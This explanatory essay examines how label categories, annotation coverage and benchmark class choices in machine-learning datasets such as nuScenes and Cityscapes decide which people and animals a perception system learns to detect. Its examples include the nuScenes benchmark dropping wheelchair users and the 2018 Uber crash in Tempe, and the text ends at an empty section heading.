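# How label categories in training data decide whose welfare an AI system protects

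## What is a label schema, and how can it decide who is protected?

A label schema is the list of categories and attributes that people may use to label data for a machine-learning system, together with the rules for applying them. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) presented recordings of street traffic in which annotators had marked 23 kinds of object, including wheelchair users. The team's object-detection benchmark built on those recordings keeps ten classes and leaves out wheelchair users, so a detector can get a perfect score without detecting any of them. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective written partly by members of the original team, reports that the dataset remains among the most widely used in research on self-driving cars.

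### The terms

These detectors learn from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. A label might be a box around a man on the pavement with the word "pedestrian". The word gives the class, or kind of object, and an attribute adds a fact about that individual object, such as whether the pedestrian is sitting or standing. The nuScenes schema has 23 classes and eight attributes. Annotators applied it to two frames from every second of recording, drawing a three-dimensional box around each object to record its position, size and heading.

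An annotation guideline is a set of written instructions that tell annotators what to label, how to label it, and what to skip. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) includes the guideline for a dataset in which annotators sorted the pixels of street photographs into classes. It defines a "person" as a human who would mainly rely on their legs to move. Someone in a wheelchair is a "rider", along with people on skateboards, horses and Segways. The visible driver of a closed car is labeled "car", because the guideline treats a hole in an object, such as a car window, as part of the object to keep the outlines simple and the work manageable.

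Annotation coverage is the share of real instances of a category in the data that carry a label. If 100 cyclists appear in a set of recordings and annotators draw boxes around 80 of them, coverage is 80 percent. The exact figure is hard to get for a large dataset because someone would first have to find every cyclist. Fong and colleagues report that the nuScenes team found several missing annotations by rendering a video of each scene with the boxes drawn in.

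During training, software calculates a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the label. It then adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce the loss. For example, if the label is "pedestrian" and a detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, a common form of loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) is about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1.

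Background is everything a detector learns not to treat as an object of interest, such as road surface, walls and, usually, anything without a box. An ignore region is a marked part of the data where the model's output is neither rewarded nor penalised. Cordts and colleagues put some pixels in classes they call void, and skipped those pixels when training their own models so that they would not affect the parameters. Bicycle racks in nuScenes work similarly. Annotators did not box the parked bicycles individually, and the scoring ignores detections inside a rack, whereas a false detection on background counts against the detector.

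Two scores come up constantly. The miss rate is the share of real instances that a detector fails to find, so a detector that finds 70 of 100 pedestrians has a miss rate of 30 percent. In practice researchers count against the labelled instances, which means that a person without a label cannot register as a miss. Average precision (AP) runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many instances of a class a detector finds with how many of its detections are false. Caesar and colleagues accept a detection as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre. They repeat the calculation for distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and then average:

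mAP = (1 / (|C| × |D|)) × Σ AP(c, d), summed over every class c in C and every distance d in D

Here C is the set of classes and D is the set of four distances. If C has ten classes, each counts for a tenth of the result, so bicycles count as much as cars no matter how many more cars there are. Classes outside C do not count toward the result.

For chatbots, the label is often a judgement about a reply. For example, annotators might read two answers to a medical question and mark the safer one. Developers train a reward model to predict such judgements, which can come from humans or AI, and then use its scores to train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

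### From the street to the car's behaviour

Suppose the entity is a woman in a wheelchair who crosses in front of the recording car. Whoever designed the schema has already decided which categories could apply to her. An annotator following the guideline picks one and draws a box around her, or overlooks her. Training software computes a loss from the labels, and the loss shapes the model that later runs in a car. In its concept for OpenLABEL, a common annotation format, the automotive standards body ASAM describes how software in the car interprets sensor data to form an image of the world, which the vehicle can use to choose its action.

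Evaluation comes last and usually relies on labels from the same schema, so it can fail to detect an omission in that schema. Engineers call these labels the ground truth, though *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that such ground truth is a construct of human consensus. Even a score based on driving decisions has this problem. Since 2020, the nuScenes benchmark has included a score that measures the difference between what a planning program would do given a detector's output and what it would do given human labels. A score of zero means no difference. If the labels leave someone out, the program plans its reference route without that person too.

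Researchers can narrow an evaluation further out of habit. KITTI, an older driving dataset, has separate results for each class and level of difficulty, but Fong and colleagues complain that most papers compare only the results for cars of medium difficulty.

The central claim is this: a loss computed from labels cannot distinguish two outcomes that the labels describe identically. Write w for what was really on the street, s(w) for the labels that the schema and guideline yield, ŷ for the model's output and L for the loss. If s(w₁) = s(w₂), then

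L(ŷ, s(w₁)) = L(ŷ, s(w₂)) for every ŷ.

Suppose one street image shows an adult on a crossing and another shows a child in the same place, with a bounding box of the same size. If both are labeled only as "pedestrian", the model receives the same penalty for missing either one. Similarly, two chatbot answers about clearing mice from a barn might differ only in how much the mice suffer. If the guideline covers only danger to the user, annotators may well rate the answers as equal, and the reward model then has no example from which to learn to prefer the answer that causes less suffering.

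This claim rules out correction only from the label-based loss, though that is the main source of correction in supervised training. The camera images of the two streets still differ, and a model may learn the difference from other training data or from an unnamed thing's resemblance to a named one. A loss that does not depend on labels, such as a collision penalty in a simulator, can also distinguish outcomes that share a label.

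### Where the idea comes from

Well before these datasets existed, the sociologists Bowker and Star (1999) studied the international classification of diseases, race classification under apartheid and catalogues of nursing work in *Sorting Things Out*. "Each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another," they wrote. They thought this was inescapable and not bad in itself, but still an ethical choice. People seldom notice the choice, they argued, because categories stay out of sight until they break down or someone contests them.

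They also paid attention to residual categories, which hold whatever fits nowhere else. They counted seven on one of their own computers, including "misc." Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, pointed to the "none of the above" option in most opinion surveys. In Cityscapes, the class "dynamic" covers movable things that belong to no other class, such as trash bins, luggage, chairs and animals, so a dog and a suitcase get the same label. Because "dynamic" is a void class, neither counts in the benchmark.

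Bowker and Star did not assume that having a name is always a benefit. Gay and lesbian advocates lobbied to remove homosexuality from the American handbook of psychiatric diagnoses. In 1997, the US government moved to let people choose more than one race on official forms. People who identified as multiracial had marched for the option, but many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed it because they feared losing distinctions that mattered for policy.

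Crawford and Paglen, in *Excavating AI*, applied this way of reading to machine learning. They divide a training set into its overall taxonomy, its individual classes and its labelled images, and argue that each level is political. Their main case is ImageNet, a set of over 14 million images from the internet, sorted into more than 20,000 categories. Of those categories, 2,833 are kinds of person, and many are insults. One photograph of a toddler in tattered clothes, clutching a doll, is labelled "toy". To show the effect of such labels, they trained a model on the person categories alone and let members of the public upload pictures of themselves for it to label. In a statement reported by The Art Newspaper (2019), they said the ImageNet team would remove half of the 1.5 million images in those categories.

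The demonstration shows a model reproducing its training labels in its output. It is weaker evidence about systems in use, since the subset of ImageNet used in the field's best-known competition did not include the person categories. Most of the essay's examples also concern people whom a dataset labels badly, whereas the nuScenes benchmark has no category for wheelchair users. The essay criticizes JAFFE, a 1998 set of photographs of ten Japanese women making facial expressions, and Lyons (2020), one of the dataset's creators, responded with a critical commentary, *Excavating "Excavating AI"*.

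### Five kinds of omission

A residual category is only one of the ways in which someone can disappear between the street and the score.

- Missing category: the schema has no name for the entity. Waymo, the robotaxi company, lists 23 classes for its open research dataset, with separate entries for tree trunks and curbs and none for animals. (Its own cars may well use a different list.)
- Merged category: annotators label the entity only as part of a larger class, so nobody can see its own results. Wheelchair users in Cityscapes are "riders", and a score for riders will mostly reflect cyclists if cyclists are most of the riders.
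- Dropped category: annotators labelled the entity, and someone removed it before training or evaluation, as with wheelchair users in the nuScenes benchmark.
- Partial coverage: the category exists, but many of its instances have no label. In nuScenes, annotators boxed an object only if at least one radar or lidar (laser scanner) point had landed on it, so a pedestrian whom only the cameras picked up has no box.
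- Substituted target: the label records something easier to measure than the welfare it stands for. A photograph in JAFFE has the label "sadness" because a woman posed a sad face, whatever she felt; a system meant to notice distress would learn from it to notice poses.

The repairs take different amounts of work. Restoring a dropped category takes only a decision, because the labels already exist. Splitting a merged category requires annotators to go back through the boxes of that class, and adding a missing one requires them to go back through all the data. Partial coverage can affect some classes more than others, even when it results from sensor range. Caesar and colleagues note that cars return more lidar points than pedestrians or bicycles do, because cars are larger and more reflective, so the one-point rule probably removes more boxes for distant pedestrians than for distant cars.

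If the labels measure a substitute for the intended target, the problem remains even when every instance has a label. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, describe a related fault they call conceptual overfitting, in which developers force a complex idea to fit data that represent it poorly or are irrelevant to it because this makes the model easier to build.

### What an omission does not prove

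These omissions don't show that a car will hit someone. Finding out whether a system fails to detect an entity requires testing it on new recordings in which someone has labelled that entity, and measuring how often the system misses it. The results may be reassuring, because ASAM's list of things to annotate includes free space and areas where a car cannot drive, and some datasets built on nuScenes divide the scene into small cubes and mark which ones are occupied. A car trained on such labels could detect something solid in its path without having a class for wheelchair users, but it would have no class from which to predict how the person will move.

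A system may also represent an entity but give it no weight in its decisions. Its perception software might correctly label an animal while its planning software has no rule that uses the label. A chatbot can describe the suffering of mice in detail even if no reward in its training ever depended on that suffering. Low miss rates would not rule out this kind of failure. It can be tested by changing the entity, holding the rest of the situation fixed and seeing whether the action changes.

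Judging by its documents and decisions, the nuScenes team probably did not set out to exclude animals. It chose some scenes because they contained rare classes, and gave animals as an example. It then removed animals from the detection task under a general rule against classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Responsibility is also shared. The annotation company Scale AI says that its work on nuScenes included deciding on the taxonomy and writing the labellers' instructions, while the dataset team reports the threshold in its paper. An engineer who trains a detector on the ten remaining classes may never have seen the full list of 23.

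## What happens to something that has no label?

Training usually penalises a detector for finding a person whom nobody labelled. The penalty comes from how software turns a few hand-drawn boxes into thousands of training examples. A detector scores many candidate regions of an image from 0 to 1 for how likely each is to contain, say, a pedestrian. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (Wu, Bodla and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual rule for sorting these regions. A region is a positive example if it overlaps a labelled box by more than half, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two cover, and a negative example otherwise. A region that fits an unlabelled man exactly is therefore a negative example, just like a patch of wall.

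### How a correct detection becomes an error

Detectors commonly use the logistic loss. Let z be the detector's raw output for a region, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) the score computed from it. The target y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Then

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The derivative of −log p with respect to z is p − 1, and the derivative of −log(1 − p) is p. Both cases fit one formula:

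dL/dz = p − y

Training moves z in the opposite direction to this gradient. Suppose a detector gives a real pedestrian a score of 0.8. If she has a label, the gradient is −0.2 and training pushes z up. If she has no label, the gradient is 0.8 and training pushes z down four times as hard, so one unlabelled pedestrian cancels out four labelled ones. The imbalance grows as the detector gets better. At a score of 0.99, it takes 99 labelled pedestrians to offset one without a label.

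*Self-supervised Robust Object Detectors from Partially Labelled Datasets* (2020) describes this conflict in YOLO, a family of fast detectors that compute a separate score for whether a region contains any object. YOLO may locate an unlabelled object correctly and give it an object score close to 1, but training pushes that score toward 0 because the object has no label, even while it pushes the scores of labelled objects in the same category toward 1.

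How much damage missing labels do depends on the detector's design. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, works in two stages: one network proposes regions and another classifies them. Wu and colleagues note that the proposal network trains on a small random sample of negatives, such as 128 out of hundreds of thousands, so it seldom draws one that contains an unlabelled object. When they trained the proposal network with 30 percent of the labels missing and the classifier with all of them, the detector performed as well as before. Missing labels affect the classifier more, because it sees far fewer regions and a large share of them contain objects. One-stage detectors such as YOLO have no separate proposal step. According to *S²Teacher* (2025), a method for aerial images, they treat every region that does not overlap a labelled box as a negative, so they wrongly count many more unlabelled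 objects as negatives.

Some standard training techniques make the problem worse. Focal loss, for example, multiplies the loss for each region by a weight that is small when the score is close to the target, so that training concentrates on hard cases. In its usual form, the weight for a negative example is p², where p is the score. A piece of empty road with a score of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.0025, while an unlabelled pedestrian with a score of 0.8 gets 0.64, about 250 times as much. This weighting is useful when every object has a label, but Wu and colleagues warn that unlabelled objects produce large gradients in the wrong direction.

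### What partial coverage does to the score

Now suppose annotators labelled a share c of some people who all look alike to the detector. The average gradient over them is

c(p − 1) + (1 − c)p = p − c

which is zero when p = c. The score therefore settles at the labelling rate, even though every one of these people is a person.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved a more general version. They were thinking of databases of proteins, where biologists list the members of a family but nobody lists the non-members. Let x be the example, y = 1 if it truly belongs to the class, and s = 1 if it has a label. They assume that labels fall on true members completely at random, with probability c. Since only true members have labels,

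P(s = 1 | x) = c × P(y = 1 | x)

Ordinary training estimates the left-hand side, so the score can never exceed c, even for an example that certainly belongs to the class. The scores still rank examples correctly, because every probability has been multiplied by the same number. An engineer can recover the correct decisions by dividing the scores by c or lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.5c. Elkan and Noto ran a small test with artificial data in which they labelled 20 percent of the true members, trained a classifier and rescaled its output. Where there were many data points, its decisions agreed closely with those of a classifier trained on all the labels.

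Annotators do not leave people out at random, however. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of this field, replace the constant c with a propensity score e(x), the probability that a true member with features x gets a label. One of their examples is medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed and usually not the ones a patient doesn't have. Whether a sick person sees a doctor depends partly on income and on how bad the symptoms are, so some sick people are more likely than others to look healthy in the data. With a propensity score, the result becomes

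score(x) = P(y = 1 | x) × e(x)

Suppose annotators label 40 percent of wheelchair users and 99 percent of other people. If the detector can recognise a wheelchair, its score for a wheelchair user will settle at 0.4 even when the image clearly shows a person. A car that acts only on scores above 0.5 will discard all of these detections, so it can miss every wheelchair user even though annotators labelled 40 percent of them.

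If the detector cannot tell wheelchair users from anyone else, and they make up 1 percent of people, the labelling rate it learns is an average over everyone:

0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.984

Everyone then gets a score of about 0.98, and the wheelchair users are safe. The labels are the same in both cases. A sharper camera or a larger network could therefore make a poorly covered group less safe by making its members easier to recognise.

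Lowering the threshold would not help much here. At 0.2 the car would detect wheelchair users, but it would also react to every shape with a one-in-five chance of being an ordinary pedestrian. The scores are also in the wrong order, since a shadow with an even chance of being an ordinary pedestrian scores about 0.5, above a wheelchair user in plain view. Bekker and Davis discuss a milder case, in which annotators mostly skip the examples that are hard to tell from non-members. The scores are still too low in that case, but their order stays correct. This may describe annotators who skip blurred figures at the edge of a photograph, but it does not describe annotators who skip a group that anyone can recognise.

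When a category is missing or dropped, e(x) is zero, and so is the score of anything the detector can distinguish from the labelled categories. An unlabelled person is detected only if they resemble something labelled. For example, a detector trained without a label for wheelchair users, as in the nuScenes benchmark, may still respond to a wheelchair user's head and shoulders.

All of this describes an ideal classifier, which has unlimited data and produces scores that are accurate probabilities. Real detectors fall short of this ideal, so researchers have tested them by deleting labels.

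### Experiments with deleted labels

Wu and colleagues deleted 30, 40 or 50 percent of the boxes in PASCAL VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs, and trained Faster R-CNN on the rest. They also trained it with the same boxes deleted but ignored the affected regions, so that nothing counted as background by mistake. In *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection with Sparsely Annotated Label*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) deleted up to 70 percent of the pedestrian boxes from KAIST and LLVIP, two datasets of paired ordinary and thermal images. They made small boxes more likely to be deleted because they assumed that human annotators mostly overlook small figures. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) used driving scenes from KITTI and measured average precision (AP) for cars.

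| Test | All labels | 30% deleted | 50% deleted | 70% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, mean AP (Wu and colleagues) | 81.3 | 76.8 | 69.1 | – |
| The same, with deleted objects ignored | – | 79.3 | 74.5 | – |
| KITTI cars, AP (*Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*) | 62.9 | – | 51.8 | – |
| LLVIP pedestrians, AP (Lee and colleagues) | 96.2 | 92.3 | 89.8 | 87.1 |
| LLVIP pedestrians, miss rate | 6.0 | 11.9 | 14.3 | 17.8 |
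| KAIST pedestrians, miss rate | 7.6 | 13.9 | 19.3 | 31.9 |

Average precision holds up well when annotations are missing. Wu and colleagues had expected a large drop, and concluded that detectors are "fairly robust to missing annotations". Their explanation matches Elkan and Noto's result. The scores fall, but their order mostly stays the same, and average precision depends on that order. When Wu and colleagues counted only detections above a threshold, the gap between the two detectors grew as they raised the threshold. They advise engineers to tune the threshold separately for each class. That won't help wheelchair users whom the schema has merged into a larger class, because the whole class shares one threshold.

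The two LLVIP rows come from the same detectors. With 30 percent of the labels missing, average precision fell by only four points, but the miss rate almost doubled. Lee and colleagues measure the miss rate at settings that allow between one false detection per hundred images and one per image. This is closer to what a car needs, since it cannot brake for every false detection. A driving system could therefore miss many more pedestrians even if its average precision drops only slightly.

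The experiment by Wu and colleagues also separates two causes of the detector's decline. With half the labels deleted, the detector lost 12.2 points. It lost about 6.7 points even when the affected regions were ignored, because it had fewer examples to learn from. The other 5.4 points were lost because real objects were treated as background. A comparison by Lee and colleagues suggests that treating objects as background can matter more than the quantity of data. A detector trained on only a tenth of the KAIST images, with all their labels in place, had a miss rate of 12.7, better than the 13.9 of a detector trained on every image with 30 percent of the labels missing.

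Which labels are missing also matters, though the effect on the average was small here. Deleting 30 percent of the KAIST labels at random produced a miss rate of 13.0, compared with 13.9 when small figures were more likely to be deleted. These are averages over all pedestrians, so the miss rate for a small group could be far higher without changing them much. None of these experiments deleted the labels of a recognisable group of people and then measured that group alone, so the wheelchair example remains a prediction from theory. Such an experiment would be easy to run on any dataset that labels such a group.

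### Ignoring, sampling and guessing

The simplest repair is to multiply the gradient by a number m that is 0 inside an ignore region and 1 elsewhere, giving m(p − y). This requires knowing where the unlabelled objects are. Wu and colleagues knew because they had deleted the boxes themselves, but in a real dataset annotators have to mark the regions, which takes some of the effort of labelling the objects.

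*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) presents street images from 12 European countries, with about 238,000 labelled people and about 95,500 ignore regions. Its benchmark also ignores people who are sitting or lying down and people behind glass, so a detector's score is the same whether it finds or misses someone slumped on a kerb.

Ignoring can help a category with very few labels. *Label, Verify, Correct* (2021) deals with detectors that have many examples of some categories and only 30 of each new one. The detector first learns the familiar categories, and in that phase every instance of a new category counts as background. Later in training, adding ignore regions over likely but unconfirmed objects raised average precision on the new categories by 4.4 points. The method goes further than setting m to zero, since it trains the proposal network to propose these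 regions.

Training can't ignore everything without a label, because a detector that hasn't learned what a wall looks like will report pedestrians everywhere. With 30 percent of labels missing, Wu and colleagues tried using only those negative regions that slightly overlapped a labelled object. This scored 74.7, worse than the 76.8 from doing nothing. Their own method keeps every region but gives less weight to those far from any labelled box, and it scored 78.2.

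*LVIS* (2019), a dataset with more than a thousand categories, handles the problem by recording what annotators checked. For each category, there is one set of images in which they outlined every instance and another in which they confirmed that there are none. In all other images the category's status is unknown, and the benchmark does not count detections of it as right or wrong. If annotators never checked a photograph for prams, for example, the benchmark does not penalize a detector that finds one there. *LVIS* calls this a federated dataset because it in effect combines many small single-category datasets.

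That rule applies to scoring, and training needs a separate one. *Probabilistic two-stage detection* (2021) explains that treating every unlabelled object in LVIS as a negative makes a detector "too pessimistic" about rare classes, while training only on the annotated images leaves it poor at recognising background. The compromise is to compute the loss for about 50 classes per image, made up of the classes labelled in that image and a random sample of others. A class's chance of being sampled is proportional to the square root of its frequency, so a class 100 times rarer than another is sampled a tenth as often. This reduces the harm from treating unlabelled instances of rare classes as negatives.

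Open Images, a dataset with 600 object classes, leaves many objects unlabeled. Wu and colleagues show a photograph of a living room in which annotators boxed two sofas and a coffee table but left out objects from at least four other classes, including a pillow. They cite an estimate that the labels in a later version of the dataset cover 43 percent of the objects present. On 50 of the Open Images categories, ordinary training gave a mean average precision of 42.6, and their reweighting method raised it to 45.9.

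A more ambitious repair lets the detector fill in the missing labels. It runs on the training images, and its most confident predictions become new labels, called pseudo-labels. With 30 percent of the KAIST labels missing, the version by Lee and colleagues cut the miss rate from 13.9 to 8.6 percent, close to the 7.6 percent from ordinary training with all the labels. Pseudo-labels can also make a detector worse. A rival method raised the miss rate from 7.6 to 9.9 percent when applied to the complete KAIST labels.

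*MonoSAOD* (2026), which works on detecting objects in three dimensions from a single camera, criticises earlier methods for choosing pseudo-labels mainly by confidence. The arithmetic above gives another reason to worry. The method of Lee and colleagues adds a permanent new label only if the score exceeds 0.9, and *Label, Verify, Correct* looks for candidates above 0.8. Wheelchair users whose scores have settled at 0.4 would never qualify. The method would fill in the missing labels of the people who already have the best coverage, and the gap between the groups would widen. (A threshold set separately for each group would avoid this, but only if someone had thought to define the group.)

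*Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) changes the loss to account for the uncertainty, treating a region without a label as unlabelled rather than as background. This improved detectors over a wide range of label deletion rates. With no labels deleted, it still gave a gain of 0.2 to 0.3 points, possibly because the original datasets were already missing some labels.

None of these methods adds a label that the schema lacks. LVIS cannot record which images annotators checked for a category that nobody listed, and a pseudo-label must belong to an existing class. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) criticizes this whole line of work for assuming a fixed list of classes and so implicitly treating everything outside it as background.

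### The crash in Tempe

The harm discussed so far has been a low score. A fatal crash in 2018 shows how categories can affect what a car does after its sensors have detected a person.

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was 49 (KPBS, 2019) and was walking her bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. It published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and gave more detail on the software in its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

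The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the goal assigned to its class and from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along the lane. If the class changed, the software stopped using the history and began again.

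The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other". It predicted that they would stay where they were, and treated them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's observed speed and direction to predict that she would cross elsewhere, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

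| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
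| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The car was travelling at about 45 miles (72 kilometres) per hour, and for the first four seconds its software generated no plan to avoid her. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it generated a plan to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she had moved too far for that plan to work, and the software detected an emergency.

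The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay for situations that called for very hard braking, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, even the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent the collision. In such cases it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles (63 kilometres) per hour.

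The classes caused harm because the software used them to predict movement. When it classified Herzberg as a "vehicle" or "bicycle", it predicted that she would continue along her lane, and when it classified her as "other", it predicted that she would stand still. She was walking across the road, and the sensors had been recording her positions for more than five seconds. But each time her class changed, the software disregarded the earlier positions, which would have corrected its prediction.

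Uber's software had no goal for people crossing between junctions, although the company covered jaywalkers in its training for the test cars' operators. The cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing this way.

Still, the crash is only partial evidence for the argument about labels. The software had a class for pedestrians, and the reconstruction does not establish why the software failed to apply it to a woman with a bicycle. Gaps in the training labels are only one possible reason. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, on which she had been streaming a video. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment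 and supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak state oversight. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In a later closed-course reconstruction, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. It also added crossing the road between junctions to a pedestrian's possible goals, and removed the braking delay. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of the software from September 2018. In this simulation, the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. That version included all these changes and others,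 so the simulation doesn't show how much each one contributed.

### Can a car avoid something it cannot name?

An engineer might reply that a car doesn't need to classify an object to avoid it, only to detect that something solid is in the way. The Tempe data partly support this. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software had no label for Herzberg but still planned a route around her. The plan failed because the software treated her as stationary. A person walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second covers about two metres in that time, more than half the width of a typical lane.

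A car can also correct that mistake without naming the object. Software can use an object's last few positions to work out its speed and direction and project its path, whether it is a woman, a deer or a shopping trolley. Uber in effect adopted this approach when it decided to keep the tracking history. Based on the crash, the sensible version of the reply is that estimates of an object's position and movement should never depend on its class.

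Class-agnostic detectors are a problem for this reply. They look for objects of any kind, but they learn to do so from labelled boxes, so the label schema still affects their training even though their output has no class names. YOLO's object score, for example, does not distinguish a dog from a suitcase, but its target is zero for anything without a box, so an unlabelled dog still trains it to treat dogs as background. The proposal network in *Label, Verify, Correct* had the same fault until the ignore regions were added.

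Researchers are now trying to train detectors to report unknown objects as unknown. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection*, from August 2026, recovers missing labels for known classes and looks for regions that the model interprets inconsistently in different views of the image. It treats these regions as possible unknown objects and trains the detector to keep them distinct from known ones. This could help something strange enough to confuse the model, but it seems less promising for an animal that the model has confidently learned to treat as part of the verge.

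A more radical alternative is occupancy detection, in which the software estimates which small cubes of space around the car are occupied. Its training data can come from laser measurements, because a pulse that bounces back has hit something, whether or not that thing has a label. For large objects such as a fallen tree or an overturned trailer, this should remove most of the dependence on a list of categories.

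Small bodies are harder to detect because they can fit between laser beams. If neighbouring beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, the gap between them at 50 metres is about 35 centimetres, and a cat 25 centimetres tall can stand in it without reflecting a pulse. The scoring can hide such failures. Suppose the cubes are 40 centimetres wide and a scene contains 10,000 occupied ones, most of them road, walls and parked cars. A child 1.2 metres tall fills about three. A system that misses the child completely loses 0.03 percent of the occupied cubes, so it could miss every child in the data and still get a good overall score. Someone could find this out only by reporting the results for children separately, which requires a label for children.

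A laser sensor can register a drifting plastic bag, a clump of tall grass and a curled-up dog as the same few occupied cubes near the ground. A car that brakes hard for all of them will eventually cause a rear-end collision, and Uber's braking delay shows how far engineers may go to avoid false alarms. So the software needs a rule for which occupied cubes justify an emergency stop. A rule based on size or density will probably exclude small animals and people lying in the road, while a rule based on what the object is requires label categories again. Robotaxi companies face this choice with animals in particular.

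Labels also help predict movement that has not started. Software can predict the path of someone who is already walking, as Herzberg was, by extending their current motion forward. But a child waiting at the kerb with a ball is not moving, and neither is a post of the same height. A careful driver slows down for the child because children sometimes run into the road. Software that records only the space an object occupies and its current motion would treat the child and the post alike.

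## How did wheelchair users drop out of a driving benchmark?

Wheelchair users dropped out of the nuScenes detection benchmark when Caesar and colleagues reduced the number of classes, a step they describe in a few lines of their supplementary material. They merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten: car, truck, bus, trailer, construction vehicle, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, traffic cone and barrier. The table lists the classes for people and animals, with the number of boxes for each in the training and validation recordings. Removed classes are marked "void".

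| Annotators' class | Boxes | Benchmark class |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | Pedestrian |
| Police officer | 727 | Pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | Void |
| Animal | 787 | Void |
| Wheelchair | 503 | Void |
| Personal mobility (scooters, Segways and the like) | 395 | Void |

Each box marks one object in one frame. At two labelled frames per second, a person who stays in view for a whole 20-second recording gets about 40 boxes, so the 503 wheelchair boxes could come from as few as 13 people.

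### Merging before counting

Rarity alone does not explain which classes the benchmark kept. Police officers stayed in even though they have fewer boxes than strollers or animals. Of the four classes that became "pedestrian", only adults pass the threshold of 10,000. The other three stayed in because the team merged them with adults.

The benchmark could have merged wheelchair users into its pedestrian class too. Their full class name is "human.pedestrian.wheelchair", and strollers and personal mobility devices have the same prefix, so all three are already kinds of pedestrian in the dataset's own hierarchy. A plausible reason not to merge wheelchair users is that the benchmark also scores the size, heading and speed of each detection, and someone in a wheelchair is lower than someone on foot and moves differently. But the team accepted similar differences elsewhere, for example by putting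 rigid and articulated buses in one class.

At least one removal does not fit the stated rule. The removed class covered things people push or pull, such as shopping carts, luggage and trash cans. A chart in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) shows that this class was more common than bicycles or buses, both of which the benchmark kept. The benchmark's team may have left it out because pushed and pulled objects vary a lot in shape.

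Merging kept children in the benchmark but made their results invisible. Their share of the merged class is

2,066 / (208,240 + 9,161 + 2,066 + 727) = 0.9 percent

A detector that missed every child and found everyone else would still find 99.1 percent of pedestrians. Pedestrians are one of the ten classes in the overall average. If their average precision (AP) fell by the same 0.9 points, the overall score would fall by less than 0.1 points, and a one-point gain in AP for traffic cones would offset the loss.

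### Is a correct detection a mistake?

If a detector reports a wheelchair user as a pedestrian, which is about the best it can do with ten classes, the published rules imply that this counts as a false positive. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard metric as treating every detection that doesn't match a labelled box of its own class as false. The benchmark has no box of any class for the wheelchair user, and bicycle racks are the only objects that Caesar and colleagues say the scoring ignores. The detection could still count as correct if it were close enough to match an undetected pedestrian, such as someone pushing the wheelchair. This is an inference from descriptions of the metric, and the scoring code in the public development kit would settle it.

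A detector that found all 220,194 labelled pedestrians and also reported all 503 wheelchair boxes as pedestrians would have a precision of 99.8 percent. Few engineers would notice so small a penalty, or change a detector to avoid it. Training has a larger effect, because an engineer who trains on the ten classes in the usual way teaches the detector to treat wheelchair users as background.

Caesar and colleagues took more care with parked bicycles. They ignored bicycle racks in the scoring, and when they trained PointPillars, one of their own detectors, they also deleted the laser points inside the racks. They could have treated wheelchair users the same way without any new annotation.

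### The case for leaving rare classes out

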